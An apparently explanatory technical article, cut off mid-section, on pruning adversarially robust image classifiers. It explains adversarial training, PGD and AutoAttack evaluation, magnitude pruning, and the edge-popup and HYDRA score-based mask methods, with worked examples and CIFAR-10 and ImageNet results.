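# Learning which weights to prune from a robust loss: HYDRA and score-based pruning masks

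## Robust training and network pruning in brief

Neural network pruning deletes some of a network's weights, its trainable numbers, to make it smaller. The practice dates from the late 1980s, and for ordinary image classifiers the crude rule of deleting the weights closest to zero works well. The same rule does far more damage to a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead attaches a trainable score to every weight, adjusts the scores to limit the network's errors under attack, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. It is one of many methods that try to make a network small while keeping it robust. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) counted 26 such methods.

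### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one number per class; its answer is the class with the largest number. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier correctly puts an image $x$ in class $c$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for $x$ as an image $z$ that the classifier puts in another class, that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and whose values are all legal pixel values. The distance $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

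Most work on pruning robust networks measures distance in the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. The usual budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value change at once by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Sehwag and colleagues (2020) used it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still used it. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Sehwag and colleagues halved it to 4/255.

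The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of the images, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the loss were small for every allowed $\delta$, no attack within the budget could succeed.

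Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). For each image it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
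4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the legal range, then return to step 2.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack rounds with a step of 2 pixel levels and a budget of 8, then updated the weights on the perturbed images as if these were ordinary training data. Because each update needs seven extra gradient computations, adversarial training takes several times as much compute as normal training. Every method that trains scores on an attacked network has the same overhead again when it trains the scores.

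To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final loss values were close together, with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same wide architecture after ordinary training, so robustness came with lower clean accuracy. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the robust network classified 45.8% of images correctly, which they judged far from satisfactory.

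Later variants change the loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) presents TRADES, which adds a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images to a term for clean accuracy. MART puts extra weight on images that the network tends to get wrong.

Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be large, which bears directly on pruning. A robust classifier has to separate the whole boxes of allowed perturbations around the points, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. When Mądry's group trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could turn the same architecture into an accurate classifier. Sehwag and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained VGG-4, a small convolutional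 network, from scratch with 75% of its weights missing. Ordinary training reached 92% of the full network's accuracy, but adversarial training reached only 74% of the full network's accuracy under attack.

### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Robustness can be measured in two ways. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget. It is a lower bound, since the proof may fail for an image that has no such adversarial example.

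Croce and Hein mention a network for classifying handwritten digits whose certified accuracy, 93.32%, is close to its 93.96% accuracy under their strongest attack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures. On harder image sets the gap is usually much wider, and researchers tend to certify against smaller perturbations. Sehwag and colleagues measure accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but certified accuracy at 2/255, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

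Some certificates come from a calculated upper bound on the worst-case loss. Others come from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used smoothing to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations whose Euclidean length ($\ell_2$ norm) is below 0.5. This limit is small, since changing a single colour value by half its range reaches it even if the rest of the image stays the same.

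Empirical robustness figures depend on the strength of the attack used to measure them, and plain PGD has known weaknesses. Croce and Hein point to its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result, and its usual loss function, the cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then stalls, which makes the network look robust. A third problem is that most papers ran only PGD or something weaker.

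Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings the user does not tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are all multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

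Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which needs much more computation. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against the adaptive cross-entropy attack alone, but 40.22% against all of AutoAttack's attacks.

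For networks trained in the standard way, accuracy is a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The dense VGG-16 that Sehwag and colleagues start from, a 16-layer convolutional network, scores 51.9% under 50-step PGD and 48.3% under AutoAttack. This gap matters because many of the reported differences between pruning methods are no larger. Only 9 of the 26 methods surveyed by Piras and colleagues were tested with AutoAttack in their original papers, though some of the others are older than the test.

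### Masks, layer budgets and the three-step pipeline

A pruning mask assigns a zero or a one to each weight. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry keeps the weights marked one and sets the others to zero. For the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6, the mask 1, 0, 0, 1 keeps the first and last. The pruning ratio, or sparsity, is the share of weights removed, here 50%. Magnitude pruning would produce the same mask at that ratio because it removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they matter least to the network's output. The literature often abbreviates this method to LWM, for lowest weight magnitude.

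Pruning ratios in the robust-pruning literature can be very high. The VGG-16 of Sehwag and colleagues has 15.3 million weights before pruning, 1.53 million at a ratio of 90%, and about 153,000 at 99%. This hundredfold reduction in weights does not make the network a hundred times faster. As Piras and colleagues note in their survey, networks with scattered single weights missing run only a little faster on ordinary hardware. Removing whole filters, the units of a convolutional layer, speeds up the network more directly but loses more accuracy at the same ratio.

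A pruning ratio for the whole network does not determine how many weights each layer keeps. A layer's budget is the share of its weights that it may keep. A uniform budget gives every layer the same share, even though layers can differ greatly in size. The first layer of VGG-16 has 1,728 weights (64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels over 3 colour channels), while its largest layers have about 2.4 million each. At a pruning ratio of 99%, the first layer keeps 17 weights and each of the largest keeps more than 23,000. Other methods rank all the weights in the network together or choose each layer's budget separately. The survey counts 11 methods with uniform budgets, including HYDRA, and 15 without.

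Most of these methods also follow a procedure that Han and colleagues described for ordinary networks in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015): train a dense network, remove the weights below a threshold, then retrain the ones that remain. They called retraining critical because a pruned network loses a lot of accuracy without it. The robust version keeps the same steps but uses adversarial training, or training for certificates, instead of ordinary training in the first and last. The last step is called fine-tuning. Some researchers repeat pruning and fine-tuning several times, removing a few more weights on each pass, but the comparisons that Piras and colleagues reviewed found negligible differences from pruning once.

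### The mask problem

Whatever loss the first and last steps use, the middle step still has to produce a mask. Magnitude pruning does so without consulting any loss. Sehwag and colleagues instead wrote the choice down as an optimization problem:

$$\hat{m} = \underset{m \in \{0,1\}^N}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L_{\text{rob}}(\theta \odot m,\, x,\, y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le k$$

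The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, so $\theta \odot m$ is the pruned network. $N$ is the number of weights in the dense network, $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, and $k$ is the number of weights to keep, so the pruning ratio is $1 - k/N$. The robust loss $L_{\text{rob}}$ is either the worst-case loss of adversarial training or a loss designed for certified robustness. In practice, the expectation is an average over the training images.

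The weights $\theta$ stay at their pretrained values throughout, so the formula scores a mask by how well the network performs right after pruning, before any fine-tuning. It does not account for the possibility that the best mask at that point may not be the best after fine-tuning.

Trying every mask is infeasible even for very small networks. There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100. For VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, the number of masks that keep 153,000 of 15.3 million weights has about 372,000 digits, and fixing a uniform budget for each layer barely reduces the digit count. Each mask would also need its own attack on the training images to measure its robust loss, since perturbations that fool one pruned network may not fool another.

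Testing the weights one at a time does not solve this problem, because the value of a weight depends on which others remain. Two weights may do much the same job, so that deleting one is harmless but deleting both is not. Ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the mask either, because it works in small steps and each mask entry must be 0 or 1. Piras and colleagues class the problem as non-convex and combinatorial, and the adversarial pruning methods in their survey are largely different ways of avoiding it. Some delete the smallest weights. Others first solve a relaxed version with an optimization technique called ADMM, which gradually shrinks the less useful weights, and then delete the smallest. HYDRA and its relatives give each weight a real-valued score that gradient descent can adjust, and use the ranking of the scores to decide which weights to keep.

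## Pruning by weight size and the first learned masks, 2015 to 2019

HYDRA combined two lines of work. In the first, researchers trained a network and then deleted its smallest weights, and from 2019 they also did this to networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. In the second, they left the weights fixed, often at random values, and trained only a mask that determined which ones to keep.

### Weight size as a guide

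Magnitude pruning became established through results on ordinary image classifiers. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the ImageNet version of VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, without raising either network's error rate. These reductions took several rounds of pruning and retraining, but the team could delete half of AlexNet's weights without any retraining or loss of accuracy.

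They gave each layer its own threshold, a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights, and set it lower for layers where pruning hurt accuracy more. The first convolutional layer was the most sensitive. In VGG-16 it kept 58% of its weights, while the largest fully connected layer kept 4%.

The reasoning behind the rule is that a weight multiplies the signal passing through it, so a weight near zero passes on very little. A Taylor expansion makes the assumption more exact. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight $\theta_i$, and $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, deleting the weight changes the loss by about

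$$\Delta L \approx -g_i\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}h_i\theta_i^2$$

At the end of training the gradients are close to zero, which leaves the curvature term. If every weight had the same curvature, ranking weights by absolute value would also rank them by how much removing them increases the loss. Older methods such as Optimal Brain Damage estimate the curvature, which takes extra computation. Magnitude pruning uses neither $g$ nor $h$, so the loss affects the mask only through the trained weights.

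Experiments on small networks suggest another reason why pruning the smallest weights works. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) studied sparse networks that train well from their original starting weights. Freezing the pruned weights at zero usually worked better than freezing them at their starting values. At high pruning ratios, it worked better still to freeze at zero only the pruned weights that training had moved towards zero, and to freeze the other pruned weights at their starting values. Their explanation is that weights with small final values have mostly shrunk during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction.

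### Magnitude pruning of robust networks

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, applied the rule to CIFAR-10 networks they had trained against PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. Their method followed two principles: pre-training and fine-tuning should use the same robust loss, and the pruning rule should not depend on that loss. The same four researchers dropped the second principle a year later, when they trained HYDRA's pruning scores on a robust loss.

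They deleted weights in 40 small steps and fine-tuned for five epochs (passes through the training data) after each step. The table gives their VGG-16 results as accuracy under a PGD attack followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Pruning ratio | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 43.3 / 81.6 | – | – |
| 50% | 40.0 / 78.1 | 31.8 / 84.9 | 41.4 / 80.9 |
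| 75% | 28.4 / 63.2 | 32.9 / 85.9 | 40.8 / 80.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 / 10.0 | 22.9 / 86.1 | 39.8 / 78.4 |

Without fine-tuning, the network with 90% of its weights removed does no better than random guessing among ten classes. Ordinary fine-tuning raises clean accuracy above that of the dense network but loses almost half of the robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning loses only 3.5 points of robust accuracy, so magnitude pruning works well at this ratio when adversarial fine-tuning follows it.

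Certified robustness was even more fragile. Five epochs of ordinary training, without any pruning, cut one network's certified accuracy from 51% to 6.5%. To find out why, the researchers compared the gradients of the ordinary and certified losses at the same weights and found that they had opposite signs in 52% of cases. They took this as evidence that the two losses conflict, but the gradients of two unrelated losses would also have opposite signs about half the time.

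Whether pruning reduces robustness more than clean accuracy depends on the experiment. In 2019 Sehwag and colleagues first pruned without fine-tuning. The adversarially trained VGG-16 lost 5% of its original robust accuracy at a pruning ratio of 49%, and 5% of its clean accuracy at 59%. In a network trained for certified robustness, both measures fell by 5% at a ratio of 49%. They concluded that robustness is almost as stable under pruning as clean accuracy.

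Training sparse networks from scratch gave a wider gap, as in the VGG-4 with 75% of its weights missing. When Sehwag and colleagues trained that network against a weaker attacker, with a budget of 2/255, the gap narrowed only a little, and the network kept 79% of the dense network's robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell more slowly in larger networks such as VGG-16, but still faster than clean accuracy.

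These results are compatible because deleting weights from a finished network measures the damage from deletion, whereas training a sparse network from scratch measures how well it can learn the task. The poor results from scratch help explain why researchers start from a dense network. Sehwag and colleagues compared the two approaches on VGG-16 by removing 90% of the filters in each layer. The network they trained dense, then pruned and fine-tuned, reached 41.6% robust and 69.0% clean accuracy. A network of the same size trained from scratch reached 37.8% robust and 59.2% clean accuracy.

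The 2019 experiments on adversarially trained networks stopped at a tenfold reduction in weights. In the later HYDRA experiments, pruning 99% of VGG-16's weights by magnitude and then fine-tuning adversarially reduced robust accuracy from 51.9% for the dense network to 34.1%.

### Masks trained over fixed weights

The idea of training a mask by gradient descent came from work with other aims. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) used masks to let one network handle several tasks without forgetting earlier ones. It kept the weights of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet fixed and gave each weight a trainable number. A weight stayed in use if its number was at least 0.005. All the numbers started at 0.01, so training began with the complete network. Each new task needed only a new mask, which took one bit per weight to store.

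Masks for five more tasks brought total storage to 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six separate networks. On photographs of cars, the masked network had an 11.87% error rate, compared with 12.49% for a network fine-tuned on that task alone. Masking can therefore change a network's behavior to a surprising degree. But compression was not the aim, and the fixed threshold gave no control over how many weights were kept.

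Mallya and colleagues noticed that the gradient for each trainable number is proportional to the weight it belongs to, so layers with larger weights receive larger updates. They could offset this by initializing the numbers in proportion to the weights, or by initializing them all to one constant and using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each number. The second option was about 2% more accurate.

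Zhou and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, made a magnitude mask from the result, and applied that mask to the original random weights. Without further training, accuracy rose from the 10% expected by chance to nearly 40%. Keeping only those weights that also had the same sign before and after training raised it to 80%. They used the name "supermasks" for masks that raise an untrained network's accuracy above chance.

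They then trained the mask directly. Each weight had a probability of staying in the network, and every forward pass drew a new random mask from these probabilities. This reached 95.3% on the digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Their best variant replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign and scaled up the surviving weights to compensate for the pruned ones. It reached 98.0% and 76.5%, close to the 97.7% and 78.3% of networks with trained weights. As in Piggyback, the pruning ratio could not be set directly. It ranged from 7% to 89% depending on the mask's starting values.

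### Edge-popup

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random sampling held this method back. In a large network, training almost never samples the same subnetwork twice, so the gradients are noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, replaces sampling with a score for each weight. On each forward pass, every layer keeps the top $k$% of its weights by score, with the same $k$ for all layers. Only the scores change during training, and all weights, including those in the first and last layers, stay at their random starting values. Weights outside the subnetwork still receive score updates, so they can return, or "pop up".

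The method ranks weights by the absolute value of their scores, so a weight with a stored score of −3 outranks one with a score of 2. The paper's main text describes the scores as positive and says that the method keeps the highest. According to a footnote, the scores stay positive because the method takes their absolute value, which the published code does just before ranking.

On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues searched for subnetworks with 30% of the weights. In a Wide ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with extra-wide layers, they found one with 20.6 million random weights and an accuracy of 73.3%, the same as a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights. The dense Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when all its weights are trained. The subnetwork reached 73.3% when all the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, but weights from a normal distribution gave only 67.95%.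 On CIFAR-10, a wide enough six-layer convolutional network contained a subnetwork of random, untrained weights, half the total, that matched the trained dense network.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy was best when the subnetwork kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and poor when it kept almost all or almost none of them. They attribute this to the number of possible subnetworks, which is largest when half of the weights stay. Robust pruning for compression aims to remove 90% to 99% of the weights, which leaves far fewer possible subnetworks in each layer.

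They also trained the weights of their subnetworks. The ResNet-50 subnetwork reached 73.6% accuracy, but a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size reached 73.5%. The masks suited the particular random weights they were chosen for and gave almost no advantage once training changed those weights. A method that fine-tunes after choosing a mask may therefore lose the mask's advantage, although this result may not apply to a network that starts from trained weights.

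Later researchers kept the scores but changed what happens to the pruned weights. *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023) describes one such method, IteRand, which finds better subnetworks by regularly giving these weights new random values.

### Where the score update comes from

Let $\theta_i$ be a fixed weight, $m_i$ its mask entry and $s_i$ its score. The network computes with the masked weight $w_i = \theta_i m_i$. Write $g_i = \partial L/\partial w_i$ for the gradient of the loss at the masked weight. This gradient exists even when $m_i = 0$, because it measures how the loss would respond if the zero moved slightly. By the chain rule,

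$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\cdot\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial m_i}\cdot\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_i} = g_i\,\theta_i\cdot\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_i}$$

The last factor causes the trouble. A slight change in a score almost never alters the ranking, so the mask does not change and the derivative is zero. The scores would never move. The straight-through estimator replaces this factor by 1, as if the keep-or-drop step simply passed on its input. With a step size of $\alpha$, the update becomes

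$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \alpha\, g_i\,\theta_i$$

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) attributes the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It also describes the estimator as biased, with the correct gradient sign guaranteed for a single layer of neurons but not through several hidden layers.

Even with the substitution, $g_i\theta_i$ estimates, to first order, the change in the loss from including a pruned weight, which moves $w_i$ from 0 to $\theta_i$. So $-g_i\theta_i$ estimates how much the loss would fall. Removing a weight already in the network moves $w_i$ from $\theta_i$ to 0, and $-g_i\theta_i$ then estimates how much the loss would rise. In both cases a larger value is a reason to have the weight in the network, and the score adds up these estimates over many batches of images.

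The first-order term is useful here because the gradient is computed on the masked network. In a dense network at the end of training, the gradient would be near zero. But a network that has just lost most of its weights is usually far from any minimum, so its gradients help identify which of the missing weights would lower the loss.

The sign of $g_i\theta_i$ shows whether gradient descent would move the weight toward or away from zero. A gradient step would change the weight in proportion to $-g_i$. If $-g_i$ and $\theta_i$ have the same sign, the weight would move away from zero, and its score rises. If the signs differ, the weight would shrink, and its score falls. This agrees with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that the weights worth deleting are those moving toward zero. *Movement Pruning* (2020) uses the same signal while training weights and scores together, and contrasts it with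 magnitude pruning, which uses only the values of the weights. Other methods discard the sign, such as one described in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) that ranks weights by $|g_i\theta_i|$. This measures how strongly the loss depends on a weight, but not whether including it would help.

When scores are ranked by absolute value, the gradient also passes back through the absolute value, which multiplies it by the sign of the score. As a result, $|s_i|$ changes by $-\alpha g_i\theta_i$.

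### The swapping argument

Ramanujan and colleagues used this update to argue that each change of the mask lowers the loss. Suppose that weight $i$ replaces weight $j$ after one step, and that both feed the same unit. Before the step $i$ had the lower score, and afterwards it has the higher one, so its score must have risen by more:

$$-\alpha\, g_i\theta_i > -\alpha\, g_j\theta_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g_i\theta_i - g_j\theta_j < 0$$

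The left side of the last inequality is the first-order change in the loss from swapping $i$ in for $j$. It is negative, so the loss falls. An extended version of the proof covers any number of swaps within one layer.

The result depends on simplifying assumptions. The proof ignores second-order terms, which is safe only if the swap barely changes the input to the next layer. A smaller step size does not ensure this, because a swap replaces one whole weight with another, however small the score change that caused it. The proof also holds the rest of the network fixed, whereas in training all layers can change their masks at the same step. It covers only the batch of images that produced the gradients, and it leaves out momentum and weight decay, which the experiments used.

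Ranking weights by the absolute values of their scores leaves another gap in the proof. Suppose a weight has a score of 0.1 and $g_i\theta_i = 0.5$, so that including it should raise the loss. A step size of 0.6 lowers the score by 0.3, to −0.2. Its absolute value rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which improves the ranking of a harmful weight. Smaller steps make this less common, but the proof does not rule it out.

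The main evidence for edge-popup is therefore the accuracy of the subnetworks it finds. The theorem explains why the direction of the update is reasonable.

### An example with four weights

Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 and can keep two of them. The scores start equal to the weights and are ranked by absolute value, so the first mask is the one magnitude pruning would choose, which makes the two methods easy to compare. Edge-popup itself starts from random scores, which later worked poorly in pretrained networks. Suppose also that the gradients at the masked weights are 0.1, −0.2, −1.5 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.6.

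| Weight $\theta$ | Gradient $g$ | $g\theta$ | Absolute score before | Absolute score after | Kept before | Kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.900 | 0.846 | yes | yes |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.440 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.45 | 0.300 | 0.570 | no | yes |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.100 | 0.112 | no | no |

The weight 0.3 starts outside the network, but the loss is very sensitive to it. Including it should lower the loss by about 0.45, and removing −0.5 should lower it by a further 0.10. The absolute score of 0.3 rises by 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and that of −0.5 falls by 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, so after a single step 0.3 replaces −0.5 in the network.

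The largest weight survives because its starting score is so far ahead, even though $g\theta$ is positive for it too, which means that removing it would lower the estimated loss. If the gradients stayed the same, the weight −0.1 would overtake it on the thirteenth step, but in a real network every swap changes the gradients.

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by absolute value, so it never prunes a weight of −0.5 to keep one of 0.3, whatever their gradients are. Fine-tuning cannot correct a bad choice, because pruned weights stay at zero.

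## HYDRA trains the scores on a robust loss, 2020

HYDRA takes its scores and its straight-through update from edge-popup. Edge-popup starts from a random network, but Sehwag and colleagues started from a network already made robust by adversarial training, trained the scores on attacked images, and then fine-tuned the remaining weights.

### The five steps

For a pruning ratio of $p$ per cent, HYDRA works as follows on CIFAR-10:

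1. Train the dense network adversarially for 100 epochs.
2. Attach a score to every weight. Each score starts in proportion to its pretrained weight, with a factor that depends on the layer.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores for 20 epochs on the robust loss.
4. In each layer, rank the weights by the absolute value of their scores, keep the top-scoring $100-p$ per cent, and set the rest to zero.
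5. Freeze the mask and train the remaining weights adversarially for another 100 epochs, starting from their pretrained values.

Steps 2 to 4 replace the deletion of the smallest weights in the three-step pipeline. In the paper's pseudocode, the cut-off in step 4 is the percentile with index $100-p$. At a pruning ratio of 99%, that would be the first percentile, and the network would keep 99% of its weights. This is a slip in the notation, since the networks in the experiments keep 1% at that ratio.

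Step 3 solves this problem:

$$\hat{s} = \underset{s \in \mathbb{R}^N}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m(s),\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $m(s)$ is the mask that keeps the top-scoring weights in each layer. The original problem limited the number of ones in the mask. Since $m(s)$ has the right number of ones whatever the scores are, gradient descent can update the scores without this constraint. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues use the same formulation for all the robust pruning methods that optimize importance scores.

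For each batch of images, score training does three things:

1. It builds the current mask from the current scores.
2. It runs PGD against the masked network to find perturbed images that raise that network's loss.
3. It computes the gradients on these perturbed images and updates all the scores by the edge-popup rule.

Training the scores on attacked images instead of clean ones can change which weights survive. Suppose a pruned weight of 0.3 has a loss gradient of −0.4 on clean images and 0.2 on attacked ones. Restoring it would lower the clean loss by about 0.12 and raise the loss under attack by about 0.06. Training on clean images would therefore move this weight up the ranking, while HYDRA would move it down.

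The attack targets the masked network, so each time the mask changes, the next batch of perturbations changes with it.

Score training starts from a poor network, because the first mask is the one magnitude pruning would choose. The weights are frozen and cannot adjust to the pruning, so the loss can fall only if better weights replace some of those the mask keeps.

HYDRA adds 20 epochs of score training to the 200 epochs of pretraining and fine-tuning, so it takes 1.1 times as many epochs as magnitude pruning. The team's 2019 recipe took longer than either, because its repeated rounds of pruning and fine-tuning came to 200 epochs after pretraining, compared with HYDRA's 120. On ImageNet the added training is longer, because Sehwag and colleagues trained the scores for 90 epochs, as long as the pretraining.

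### Accuracy under attack

The main comparison is with magnitude pruning, using the same dense network, the same ratio in every layer and the same adversarial fine-tuning. Sehwag and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a 50-step PGD attack and 10 random restarts, so an image counts as robust only if the attack fails in all ten runs. Besides VGG-16, they pruned WRN-28-4, a 28-layer residual network with layers four times the usual width. The table gives clean and then robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

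| Network | Pruning ratio | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% (dense) | 82.7 / 51.9 | 82.7 / 51.9 | – |
| | 90% | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 | 1.7 / 1.8 |
| | 95% | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 2.2 / 3.5 |
| | 99% | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 | 10.0 / 7.6 |
| WRN-28-4 | 0% (dense) | 85.6 / 57.2 | 85.6 / 57.2 | – |
| | 90% | 82.8 / 53.8 | 83.7 / 55.2 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
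| | 95% | 79.3 / 48.8 | 82.7 / 54.2 | 3.4 / 5.4 |
| | 99% | 66.6 / 36.1 | 75.6 / 47.3 | 9.0 / 11.2 |

At a pruning ratio of 90%, HYDRA gains less than two points over magnitude pruning, which needs no score training. At 99%, the gain is large on both networks. HYDRA recovers 7.6 of the 17.8 points of robust accuracy that VGG-16 loses under magnitude pruning, and more than half of the loss on WRN-28-4.

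The gain probably grows with the pruning ratio because fine-tuning can make up for a mediocre mask only while enough weights remain, as in the 30% subnetworks of Ramanujan and colleagues. When only 1% of the weights remain, they are less able to compensate for the pruned ones.

Sehwag and colleagues pruned 99% of the weights from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. HYDRA again did better than magnitude pruning, with 31.5% clean and 13.0% robust accuracy compared with 24.8% and 9.8%, but neither network would be of much practical use. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the pruned version has about 250,000 to distinguish a thousand classes.

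For the CIFAR-10 results, Sehwag and colleagues added 500,000 images to the 50,000 labelled training images, following a method that Carmon and colleagues published in 2019. The added images had pseudo-labels, meaning labels assigned by a classifier trained on the original 50,000. HYDRA and magnitude pruning both used the extra images, so the comparison between them is fair, but the accuracies are higher than those of networks trained on the standard data alone.

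In their benchmark, Piras and colleagues trained HYDRA without the extra images. Their dense VGG-16 scored 42.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.3% for the original, which was trained with the images. With 95% of the weights removed, the scores were 42.6% and 44.8%. The extra images therefore seem to have helped the dense network by more than five points and the pruned one by about two, though this estimate is rough because the results come from separate training runs. The pruned network may have less capacity to benefit from more data.

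Sehwag and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on their own networks. The accuracy of the VGG-16 pruned by 95% fell from 48.7% to 44.8%, only slightly more than the dense network's, so the pruned network's robustness is not just the result of testing with a weak attack. They also pruned 90% of the weights in a much wider network, WRN-28-10, which kept 62.24% accuracy under 50-step PGD. In May 2020 it ranked second on the public AutoAttack list of robust CIFAR-10 models, most of which were dense.

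### What the score training changes

The factor that sets the starting scores is the same for every weight in a layer, so it does not change how the weights rank. HYDRA with zero epochs of score training is therefore identical to magnitude pruning, and Sehwag and colleagues implemented their baseline this way. The two methods differ only in the swaps made during score training, so those swaps must account for the whole gain in the table.

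Sehwag and colleagues plotted histograms of the sizes of the weights that each method kept. Magnitude pruning leaves an empty band around zero because it removes every weight below a cut-off size. HYDRA kept some weights inside this band and pruned an equal number of larger ones outside it, since both methods keep the same number of weights in a layer.

Swapping weights at random would also fill in the empty band in the histograms, so the evidence that HYDRA's swaps are good comes from varying the length of score training. Sehwag and colleagues tried between one and a hundred epochs. A few were enough for a large gain in robust accuracy, and further epochs added less and less, so they settled on 20.

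They also varied the number of images used to train the scores. Small samples helped little, but the gain became substantial at about 10% of the training set, or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and kept growing with more data. One likely reason small samples helped little is overfitting. The mask has millions of entries, so the scores can fit a few hundred images without finding a network that works on new ones. Magnitude pruning avoids this problem because it uses no images to choose the mask.

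### How much of the gain is about robustness

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Sehwag and colleagues, but reviewers raised doubts that still matter for interpreting the results. One reviewer noticed that clean and robust accuracy tended to rise together, and suggested that any well-compressed network might be about as robust as a dense one. If so, HYDRA would be a better pruning method in general, with robustness as a by-product.

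As a rough test, we can divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy. This gives the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, because a network can be robust on an image only if it also classifies the clean version correctly.

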